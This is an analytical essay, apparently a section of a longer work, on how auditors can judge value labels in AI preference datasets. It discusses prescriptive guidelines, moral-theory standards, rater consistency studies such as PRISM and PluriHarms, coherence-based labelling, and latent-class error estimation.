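A developer can prescribe a reading for raters to use instead of their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive guidelines, which ask for the rater's own view, from prescriptive guidelines, which set out one view for every rater to apply. Descriptive labels work like survey responses, while prescriptive labels suit a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. The researchers think both approaches are legitimate, but they also think that developers who don't choose between them get labels that neither record a range of beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

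The choice between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines determines what an auditor can infer when raters disagree. Under descriptive guidelines, two raters may disagree because they hold different beliefs, which is what the developer wanted to find out, or because one of them made a mistake. Under prescriptive guidelines, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule is inadequate, and the auditor can read the rule to find out which.

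Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 raters judge 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Detailed rules can therefore get people to apply a standard they may not share. But a brief definition seems to leave them relying on their own views, even when the question implies that there are criteria.

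Guidelines can be very long (a set that a whistleblower leaked from Facebook ran to 300 pages), but even long ones have gaps. A rule against hitting animals doesn't cover shouting at them or spraying them with water, so the rater and the auditor both have to use their own judgement on answers that involve either. A broader rule against "unnecessary cruelty" covers these cases, but whoever applies it has to decide almost entirely for themselves what is cruel and what is unnecessary.

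Rules about observable features are easier to check, but they may leave out much of what the developer cares about. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models acting as judges agreed fairly well on whether an answer about violence refused the request. They agreed much less on whether answers were safe, and particularly weakly on cultural sensitivity.

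The auditor also needs to know which rule a rater was trying to follow. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record the guideline they used for each item, because most projects lose this information. If the rater who preferred the list cites a guideline about answering the question as asked, the auditor may find that two guidelines conflict.

### Moral theories and value profiles as standards

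The written standard could also be a moral theory. In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) call for datasets that record what particular theories imply about particular cases. They want to test language models' moral reasoning, but an auditor could use the same datasets to check labels.

Researchers often confuse two tasks: predicting how a given population would judge a question, and deriving a judgement from a theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. Someone can do one well and the other badly. Knowing that a person cares about harm isn't enough to work out which judgement she should reach, because moral theories treat harm differently. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means whatever the total, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate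 person would do.

A utilitarian who counts animals' pain would want to know whether a smack spares the dog something worse, such as running into traffic. An auditor who knows the facts can determine whether the label on the pet question fits utilitarianism without believing that the theory is true, so LaCroix and Luccioni's argument about missing moral facts doesn't apply to that judgement. The practical obstacle is that researchers don't yet share a written version of each theory. Kierans and colleagues note that each benchmark uses its own, so a model may do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another.

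Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, use a description of one person's values as the standard. They took 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, authority and abortion. They combined each profile with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and long or short, to create 288 simulated users. For each of 24 conversations, GPT-4o wrote answers that reflected opposing values, in different styles. The researchers asked two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges which answer each user would prefer. The correct choice depends on the user's profile, so the researchers can check a model's choice for a religious user without deciding whether God exists.

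The best model chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time when it had the user's full profile, which included some 200 statements about values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 per cent, partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under this condition. The 75 per cent figure still suggests that the models had trouble picking out the relevant values. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models favoured style by an average of about 33 points. Without any profile, they leaned towards secular answers. All six models are old, and newer ones may do better.

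This kind of audit treats the profile as accurate. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that real people sometimes prefer answers that conflict with their stated values, so an auditor who used real users' profiles would first have to check how well the profiles match what those users prefer.

### Fair procedures

John Rawls contrasted criminal trials with fair bets. A fair trial can still convict an innocent person, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the verdict. Any result of a fair bet is fair, because there is no separate fact about who ought to win. One could treat value labels like the results of bets, and accept any label that comes from a fair procedure. The auditor would then examine how the developer chose the raters, combined their votes and disclosed what it had done.

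The choice of raters can change the result. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ rated comments differently, in several cases, from raters who didn't. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters who had met more toxic behaviour online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated raters tended to give lower ones. Suppose that 70 per cent of professional dog trainers prefer the list of ways to discipline a pet, and 40 per cent of other dog owners do. The list wins with 55 per cent if the developer recruits equal numbers of each, but loses with 47.5 per cent if only a quarter of the raters are trainers.

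If 60 per cent of raters take one side on every one of 100 questions about religion, a majority vote gives that side all 100 labels, and the views of the other 40 per cent disappear from the data. Röttger and colleagues warn that this defeats the purpose of a descriptive dataset. The developer can keep every individual label instead, but it then needs dozens or hundreds of raters per item to represent a population properly. One study they cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

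It is also hard to say which choice of labellers would be fair. In another project, women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. That seems fair if the people a message targets should decide whether it is harassment, but not if everyone should have an equal vote. Recruiting more people may not help either. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* points out that online surveys over-represent people with easy access to the internet, and cites an argument that this bias can persist in larger samples because the data reflect inequalities in society.

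The comparison with a bet holds only if there is no independent fact about which label is right. If there is such a fact, a vote about hitting dogs is more like a trial, which can be fair and still reach the wrong verdict. Unlike the auditor's personal verdict, a fair vote may still give the losing side a reason to accept the outcome, though its fairness does nothing for the dogs, which have no vote.

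### Faithful records of prejudice

Studies cited by Röttger and colleagues found that non-Black raters were more likely to label African American English as toxic. If a rater sincerely dislikes the dialect, her labels match her attitude and will pass an audit of fidelity. If most raters share her dislike, a fair vote will produce the same labels. This is a strong objection to treating either fidelity or a fair vote as sufficient for training data.

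Defenders can reply that an auditor can confirm a label's fidelity without claiming that the label is good. An accurate record of prejudice helps a developer who wants to remove it. The developer can add a rule telling raters to ignore dialect, then count the violations. Röttger and colleagues report that targeted instructions have reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but haven't eliminated it. But a rule can also be prejudiced. If the guidelines listed common words from the dialect as signs of rudeness, the labels that followed them most closely would be the most prejudiced.

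### Choosing the standard

Choosing a standard requires a value judgement, so a sceptic will say that auditing against a stated standard only moves the circularity from the audit to the choice of standard. One developer might tell raters to prefer the answer that causes animals less pain, and another to prefer the answer that does what the user asked within the law. The rater who chose the list breaks the first standard and follows the second. A company whose raters mostly chose such lists could get a clean audit just by adopting the second standard.

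Auditing against a written standard still depends on a value judgement, but moving that judgement from the individual labels into the standard has advantages. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can review and challenge it. Values that an auditor has applied privately to 1,000 separate labels are much harder to challenge. People who reject the standard can also accept the finding that 90 labels violate it, while they would have no reason to accept that 90 labels are morally wrong.

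An auditor can make it harder to pick a convenient rule by committing to one before seeing the labels, or by reporting results under several rules. Suppose 90 labels break the rule about pain, 15 break the rule about doing what the user asked, and 10 break both. Anyone who accepts either rule has a reason to reject those 10, so the developer can remove them without deciding which rule is better. For the rest, the developer still has to choose between the rules, and the audit provides no basis for that choice.

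### Surveys presented as moral findings

The Moral Machine Experiment began as a survey, and one of its researchers described its original purpose as purely descriptive. But according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, only a month after the results were published, he and two colleagues published their proposal for automating ethical decisions by voting. Kierans and colleagues give a more recent example, the LLM Ethics Benchmark of 2025. Its creators define moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles to reach a justified conclusion. But they base the scoring on Moral Foundations Theory, which describes what people tend to care about, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, so a model could score well by sharing people's concerns without being able to apply principles.

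This mistake is easy to make with preference data because the datasets use words like "harmless" as labels, and someone who downloads one may never read the guidelines or find out who the raters were. Auditors can avoid it by naming the standard in their findings. For example, they can report that 91 per cent of labels follow the developer's guideline on animals, not that 91 per cent are correct. They should also date survey findings, since people's opinions about moral dilemmas may change quickly.

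Stating the standard helps people who read the audit, but a reward model trained on the data learns only which answer won, not the standard used to judge it. A developer who then advertises the chat model as more ethical is making a claim that the audit didn't test.

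## Whether consistent raters are more accurate

An auditor without an independent standard can still show a rater the same pair of answers twice. Suppose a rater prefers a list of ways to discipline a pet, then rejects it a week later. If one answer is better than the other, one of her two labels is wrong, and the auditor can know this without judging which answer is better. It is much less clear what the auditor learns if she chooses the list again. Some researchers would give more weight to consistent raters, but this improves the labels only if those raters are also right more often.

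Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs twice and changes her verdict on 20 of them. Each change involves one wrong verdict, so at least 20 of her 200 verdicts are wrong. On each of the other 80 pairs, she was either right both times or wrong both times. Her error rate could therefore be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. If she had never changed a verdict, it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

The auditor can narrow down the rater's error rate by assuming that all the rater's mistakes are random slips, each with the same probability $e$. A rater who judges the same item twice then changes her verdict with probability $2e(1-e)$. Setting this to 0.2 gives an $e$ of about 11 or 89 per cent, and the auditor will naturally choose 11. But if the rater has a mistaken conviction, she will make the same mistake both times, and the calculation will miss it.

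### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets that contain many value judgements. The first, PRISM, has ratings from 1,500 people, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes it as the first of its kind to target value-laden and culturally controversial prompts. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. For the second, PluriHarms, 100 Americans each scored the same 150 prompts for harm. A score of 0 meant a prompt was as harmless as asking about the weather in Seattle, and 100 meant it was as harmful as asking how to traffic children.

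The researchers used sentence-similarity software to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent raters are. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. For example, they thought it worse to ask how to win the trust of children under 12 online than that of teenagers. The counts in their appendix imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater agreed with them about which prompt was more harmful and scored it more than 15 points higher.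 The similar prompts may even have been written to differ in harmfulness. According to *PluriHarms*, a language model wrote 11 versions of each starting prompt at increasing levels of harm, and the final set could include two of them.

The PRISM figure is also uncertain. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different answers. The researchers repeated the count in an appendix with the same similarity cut-off and reported 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9 per cent were inconsistent. They don't explain why this is so much higher than 19.9 per cent. The larger count probably includes many pairs of different answers to the same opening prompt.

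The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. The rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of the 281 observations. In one pair, the first prompt asked for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for a plan to increase a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0.

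That rater was extreme, but on average raters scored the first prompt 15 points higher, so many may have seen a real difference between the two. A single researcher had decided which pairs were equivalent. In another pair, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, one on behalf of a security researcher and the other on behalf of someone studying the subject. The average scores were almost identical (48 and 49), yet 22 per cent of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. A difference in meaning can't easily explain this, because the raters didn't agree on which prompt was worse.

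### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these cases by the most likely explanation:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater had no preference to report | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
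| Constructed preference: the rater formed a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

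The first two explanations come from older research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had answered without having an opinion. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often build a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. The person who scored the Kanye West answer may have thought it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

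The 44 cases can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Only four were value-laden, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and the other as genuine but unsettled. Another 18 involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. The researchers classified all 18 as non-attitudes, but this was almost inevitable, since one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

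Some of the repeats may not have been separated in time either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two more answers at each turn, both from the model they had liked best. In one of the 44 cases, the repeated answer refers to the user's earlier question about investing, so both copies probably came from the same conversation and may have appeared side by side. Someone who sees two identical answers may score them differently because she assumes they must differ.

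An auditor should treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences differently. A developer learns nothing about values from the score for the reply to "Hello", so it makes sense to discard it. But a rater who wavers over a controversial answer may be responding to real considerations on both sides, while someone who has noticed only one side will find it easy to give the same score every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses one answer in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference.

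### Whether inconsistent raters are too permissive

The researchers claim that inconsistency makes harm labels too lenient as well as noisier. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median of a measure of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

This measure doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

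$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of her scores in random sets of the same size}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means a rater gives more similar scores to prompts on the same theme than to prompts chosen at random. The researchers interpret this as a sign of stable preferences. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful rater will then score them differently.

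The measure can also make a lenient rater look inconsistent when she isn't. Suppose a theme contains five severe prompts about cruelty to animals and five borderline ones, and the dataset also contains ten harmless prompts on other subjects. A strict rater gives 100 to everything severe or borderline, and 0 to the rest. A lenient rater gives 100 only to the severe prompts. Both apply their rule perfectly every time:

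| | Average score | Variance within the theme | Variance of all scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Lenient rater | 25 | 2,500 | 1,875 | about 1.3 |

(The last column ignores a small correction for sample size.) The strict rater looks consistent because all her scores within the theme are at the top of the scale. This tends to happen when the prompts within themes are more harmful than the rest, and it could explain some of the correlation of −0.65.

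In the extreme case, a rater who scores everything 100 would pass any test with repeated or reworded prompts, although her labels contain no information. Her inconsistency ratio is undefined because both variances are zero. Ghafouri and colleagues divide by each rater's own variance, which allows for people who use only a narrow part of the scale. But this doesn't correct for scores that cluster at one end of the scale within a theme, and they report no check for such clustering in their appendices.

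Even if the measure were sound, the 13.2-point gap wouldn't show which half of the raters was right. The inconsistent raters are permissive compared with the other half, but calling their labels biased assumes that the other half is closer to the truth.

Filtering also seems to have a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues write that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but this is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters. Removing the inconsistent half would move the overall average by half that, about 6.6 points.

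They also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to their appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. If these counts are out of all 150 prompts, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips 11.3 per cent of verdicts. The published figure is very close to the sum of the two counts, which is 28 prompts or 18.7 per cent. Some verdicts would probably also flip if half of the raters were removed at random, since the majority in a panel of five changes easily when opinion is evenly divided.

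Their data still support the more modest conclusion that removing raters from a small pool can change which prompts count as harmful. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict a rater's inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it with a questionnaire. They leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

### Order effects in moral philosophers

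In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether moral philosophers are unusually consistent about moral questions, as one might expect of people who have thought about the standard cases before. They changed the order in which people read pairs of cases. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) describes one such pair. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, a version of the footbridge case, he has to push someone into its path to save the five. Many people see nothing wrong with flipping the switch, but they approve of it less if they have just read about the push.

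The order in which scenarios were presented affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. For one type of case, Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54 per cent of philosophers gave a particular response in one order and 73 per cent in the other. Among those with a PhD in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent. Order made a similar difference to judgements about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree.

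Leaving chance variation aside, these figures mean that the response depended on the order for at least 19 philosophers in 100. If there is a correct response, each of those philosophers would have given an incorrect one in one of the two orders. We can work this out without knowing which response to the runaway boxcar case is correct, but the figures don't show which order leads to the better response.

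The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because a person may end up with different values depending on which case she considered first.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) found that order and wording had just as much influence on participants who were made to wait and encouraged to consider other versions of the scenario or other ways of describing it. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) says later studies have confirmed the 2012 findings.

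A developer therefore can't assume that a panel of ethicists will give more stable labels than other educated people. The studies used difficult, artificial cases, so ethicists may well be more consistent on everyday questions. But greater consistency wouldn't make them right, since a utilitarian and a Kantian can each give the same verdict on the push every time and still disagree with each other.

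### Labels chosen for their consistency

Researchers have also used consistency to produce labels without any raters. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It takes a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and searches for the set of labels that best fit together according to that model. It gives each set a score:

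$$U = \alpha P - I$$

Here $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, calculated as the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the labels. $I$ counts contradictions, such as when answer A is labelled better than answer B and B is also labelled better than A. $\alpha$ sets the balance between $P$ and $I$.

The search usually starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it recover from poor early labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

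Suppose three labels, for questions about training a dog, a cat and a horse, all favour the gentler answer. If the model predicts each from the other two with a probability of 0.9, then $P = 3\ln 0.9$, about −0.32. If the dog label is reversed, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 and the other two 0.7 each, $P$ falls to about −3.0, so the algorithm would restore the original label. But if all three labels favoured the harsher answer, the model might predict each from the other two just as well, and the labels would be no more contradictory. If the algorithm selects the gentle set, this is because the model has already learned to associate words such as "helpful" and "harmless" with gentle answers.

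Wen and colleagues trained models on the labels the method produced and compared them with models trained on the correct answers. The two did equally well at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and at recognizing common misconceptions. At judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, models trained on the method's labels did much better than models trained on labels from human raters. The researchers were initially so sceptical of their results that they deleted the correct answers from their files and reran the experiments.

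For mathematics, these results are good evidence that mutual consistency can lead to correct labels. For helpfulness and harmlessness, however, the "correct" answers were the majority verdicts of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The result therefore shows that the algorithm predicted the majority better than individual raters' labels did. The algorithm may have removed many slips, but the test couldn't detect a moral mistake that most people share.

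Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about as well as one trained with the company's human labels, and higher on safety. But the scores came from another of the company's reward models, so a high safety score meant the answers matched what that model had learned to reward.

In one experiment, five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was the man's. The researchers describe their labels as having "perfect consistency but bad accuracy". The labels never contradicted one another, but they were right for only 60 per cent of the test pairs and 53.8 per cent of the training pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the algorithm reached 80 per cent.

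If the algorithm scored labels only by how well they predict one another, it could get a high score by giving every example the same label, like the rater who scores everything 100. The rule against contradictions is meant to prevent this. The researchers deliberately caused a second failure by making a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and prompting the model only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than chance, even though the intended labels followed a simple rule perfectly, because the model had no basis for connecting the sun with good poetry.

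*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods like this can improve accuracy without anyone supplying correct answers because they draw on information from the model's earlier training, so the whole process is only partly unsupervised. Making labels consistent is therefore useful when the model has already learned roughly what the labels should track. For mathematics, researchers can confirm that it has. What the model has learned about values comes largely from human writing, and if that writing associates a dialect with poor advice, the most consistent labels may do so too.

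### Tests that would help to settle it

No study has compared consistent and inconsistent raters on value judgements with clearly correct answers. A developer could do this fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

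The recommended 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to identify people who answer almost at random, but too few to rank the others. If a rater's true consistency is 80 per cent, her result on 20 repeats could easily be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent.

The developer should also include reworded items, because a rater may remember her earlier choice when she sees an exact repeat. Several people would need to agree beforehand that the two wordings mean the same thing, so that the test doesn't depend on one researcher's opinion, as it did for the reactor prompts. Swapping the order of the two answers would reveal raters who tend to choose whichever comes first.

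Finally, the developer could check whether the consistent raters do better on cases that all sides agree on, both harmful and harmless. If consistent raters are more accurate, they should score the harmful items higher and the harmless ones lower than other raters do. If they are only stricter, they will score both higher. The developer should also compare filtering with removing the same number of raters at random.

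PluriHarms already contains six items that could be used for a first test. The raters scored three clearly harmful prompts at 92 on average and three clearly harmless ones at 6.6. These averages are so close to the ends of the scale that they leave little room for one group of raters to be more accurate than another. A proper test would therefore need many more items that are clear but less extreme, such as a request to help spread a cruel rumour about a classmate.

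If the consistent raters were more accurate, a developer would have some reason to trust them more on similar questions. But this might make no difference to the pet question. The rater who prefers the list and the neighbour who rejects it could both give the same verdict when asked again or when the wording changes, and both get every uncontested case right. Filtering would then keep both their labels.

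## Whether agreement between raters reveals their errors

The rater who prefers the list and the neighbour who rejects it can't both be right, but asking each again doesn't show which one is wrong. A developer could instead ask several raters about many items and study how often they agree. Doctors face a similar problem when every test for a disease is sometimes wrong, and statisticians can estimate each test's error rate from the pattern of agreement between tests. These methods can work very well in medicine, but a developer who uses them on value judgements has to assume that raters agree because they are responding to the truth and not because they share a prejudice.

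### Estimating error rates without correct answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often different observers make mistakes when they compile a patient's record. The method is a latent-class model, which treats the correct answer to each item as an unobserved category. According to the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, Dawid and Skene applied it to doctors' reports of patients' histories, but it suits any raters who sort items into categories.

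Suppose three raters each say which answer is better in 1,000 pairs. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a guess at the correct answers, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater departs from them. This gives a first estimate of each rater's error rate.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable it is that each answer is the better one, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors.
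4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For step 3, suppose the current estimates are that the raters are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. On the pet question, the first rater chooses the list and the other two choose the answer that rejects physical discipline. If the two answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of the list are now

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.96$$

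This is a probability of about 49 per cent. The list loses a majority vote by two to one, but here the most accurate rater almost outweighs the other two.

It may seem surprising that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Suppose rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever answer is better, and the raters' errors are independent of one another. Two raters agree when they are both right or both wrong. Let $c_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of pairs on which raters $i$ and $j$ agree, then

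$$2a_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j$$

Suppose the first two raters agree on 74 per cent of pairs, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $c_1^2 = 0.64$, so $c_1 = 0.8$ and the first rater is right 90 per cent of the time. The second is right 80 per cent of the time and the third 70 per cent, so the developer has worked out all three accuracies without knowing any of the correct answers.

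### Counting the unknowns

Two raters wouldn't have been enough, because many combinations of accuracy produce the same rate of agreement. If the developer knows only that two raters agree on 74 per cent of pairs, one might be right 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, or one 98 per cent and the other 75 per cent.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out how much data the general problem needs. Suppose two raters say whether each answer in a set is harmful. Their labels can combine in four ways, and the four shares must add up to 1, so the data provide three free numbers. But there are five unknowns, because each rater can miss harmful answers at one rate and condemn harmless ones at another, and the developer doesn't know what share of the answers is harmful. A third rater, or a second set of answers, brings the two counts level:

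| Raters and items | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one set | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one set | 7 | 7 |
| Two raters, two sets | 6 | 6 |
| Four raters, one set | 15 | 9 |

The third row is Hui and Walter's own solution. It works only if the two sets contain different shares of harmful answers and each rater makes errors at the same rates in both. The second condition can easily fail, since a person may make more errors judging answers about medicine than answers about pets. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when a language model acts as a judge, its error rates can depend on what it reads, so researchers can't in general carry them over from one case to another.

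All the methods in the table also assume that raters' errors are independent given the correct answer. Once we know that an answer is harmless, learning that one rater wrongly called it harmful must not make it more likely that another did too. The methods in the second and third rows need all the data to estimate their unknowns, so the developer has none left to test this assumption.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. The data came from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second had the disease. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 per cent. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed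 by growing the bacteria in a laboratory, and found that the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent of these cases.

The match is impressive, particularly because the independence assumption was questionable. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests measured a skin reaction. They could check their estimates against the bacterial cultures, whereas a developer who estimates error rates for value judgements has no comparable check.

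### The mirror image of an accurate rater

Hui and Walter's equations have two solutions that fit the data equally well. They reported one. In the other, 97.3 per cent of the people from the school district had tuberculosis, but only 28.3 per cent of those at the sanatorium did. The Mantoux test would miss over 99 per cent of the people with the disease and give a positive result for nearly 97 per cent of those without it. Hui and Walter reject this solution because they already know that the standard test has some practical value.

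The same thing happens with labels. Suppose 30 per cent of answers are harmful and three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time. All three will call an answer harmful with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.8^3 + 0.7 \times 0.2^3 \approx 0.159$$

Now suppose that the harmful and harmless answers are swapped, so that 70 per cent are harmful, and that the raters are right only 20 per cent of the time. The probability that all three label an answer harmful is $0.7 \times 0.2^3 + 0.3 \times 0.8^3$, the same as before. Every other combination of labels also has the same probability in both cases. This is true however many labels there are, so collecting more won't show which case is true.

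Analysts choose between them by assuming that raters tend to be right. They often make this assumption without stating it, by starting from the majority vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to language models acting as judges, chooses the version that agrees more with the majority.

It is enough to assume that one rater is right more often than wrong, and the equations then determine how accurate the others are. This is a much weaker assumption than the auditor of 1,000 labels needed, since that auditor had to assume they made no more than a particular number of errors. Most people would also find the mirror image absurd, because it implies that raters are usually mistaken when they call cruel advice harmful. That seems a good reason to reject it, but it is a value judgement, and Street would ask for a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on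 other value judgements.

### When raters share a prejudice

An auditor who is entitled to assume that raters lean towards the truth must still defend the assumption that their errors are independent, which is more likely to be false. Suppose raters who all grew up with the same opinions about good writing compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 700 pairs, the common opinion favours the better answer. In the other 300, the better answer is in a regional dialect and the common opinion favours the worse one. Each rater follows the common opinion 90 per cent of the time and departs from it at random, independently of the others.

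A rater can be right by following the common opinion when it is true or by departing from it when it is false. Her accuracy is therefore

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

Suppose the developer fits a latent-class model to the labels of three or more such raters. Any two of them agree on 82 per cent of pairs ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Raters who were each right 90 per cent of the time and made independent errors would agree equally often, so the model estimates these raters' accuracy at 90 per cent instead of 66. Its hidden category is the raters' common opinion rather than the truth. The model fits perfectly because the raters depart from that opinion independently. With four or more raters, the developer can test the fit, but the test will not reveal the error.

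Adding a better rater may not help either. Suppose a new rater grew up speaking the dialect. She doesn't share the common opinion and is right on 90 per cent of pairs, whether or not they involve dialect. She will match the common opinion on only 66 per cent of pairs, so the model will estimate her accuracy at 66 per cent and the others' at 90. A developer who weights raters by their estimated accuracy will then give the best rater the least weight.

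A second rater like her would make the problem visible. The two newcomers would agree with each other on 82 per cent of pairs, while a model based on the common opinion predicts about 55 per cent, so the developer could see that the labels have two sources. But the pattern of agreement would be the same if instead the newcomers had the prejudice and the original raters were responding to the truth.

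*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the assumption that medical tests err independently, given the patient's true condition, may often fail because the tests measure the same substance in the blood or because they all work better on severe cases. Statisticians can add terms to the model for these connections, but each term adds an unknown. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate. With three raters, the model has seven unknowns even without the extra terms, and the data provide only seven free numbers.

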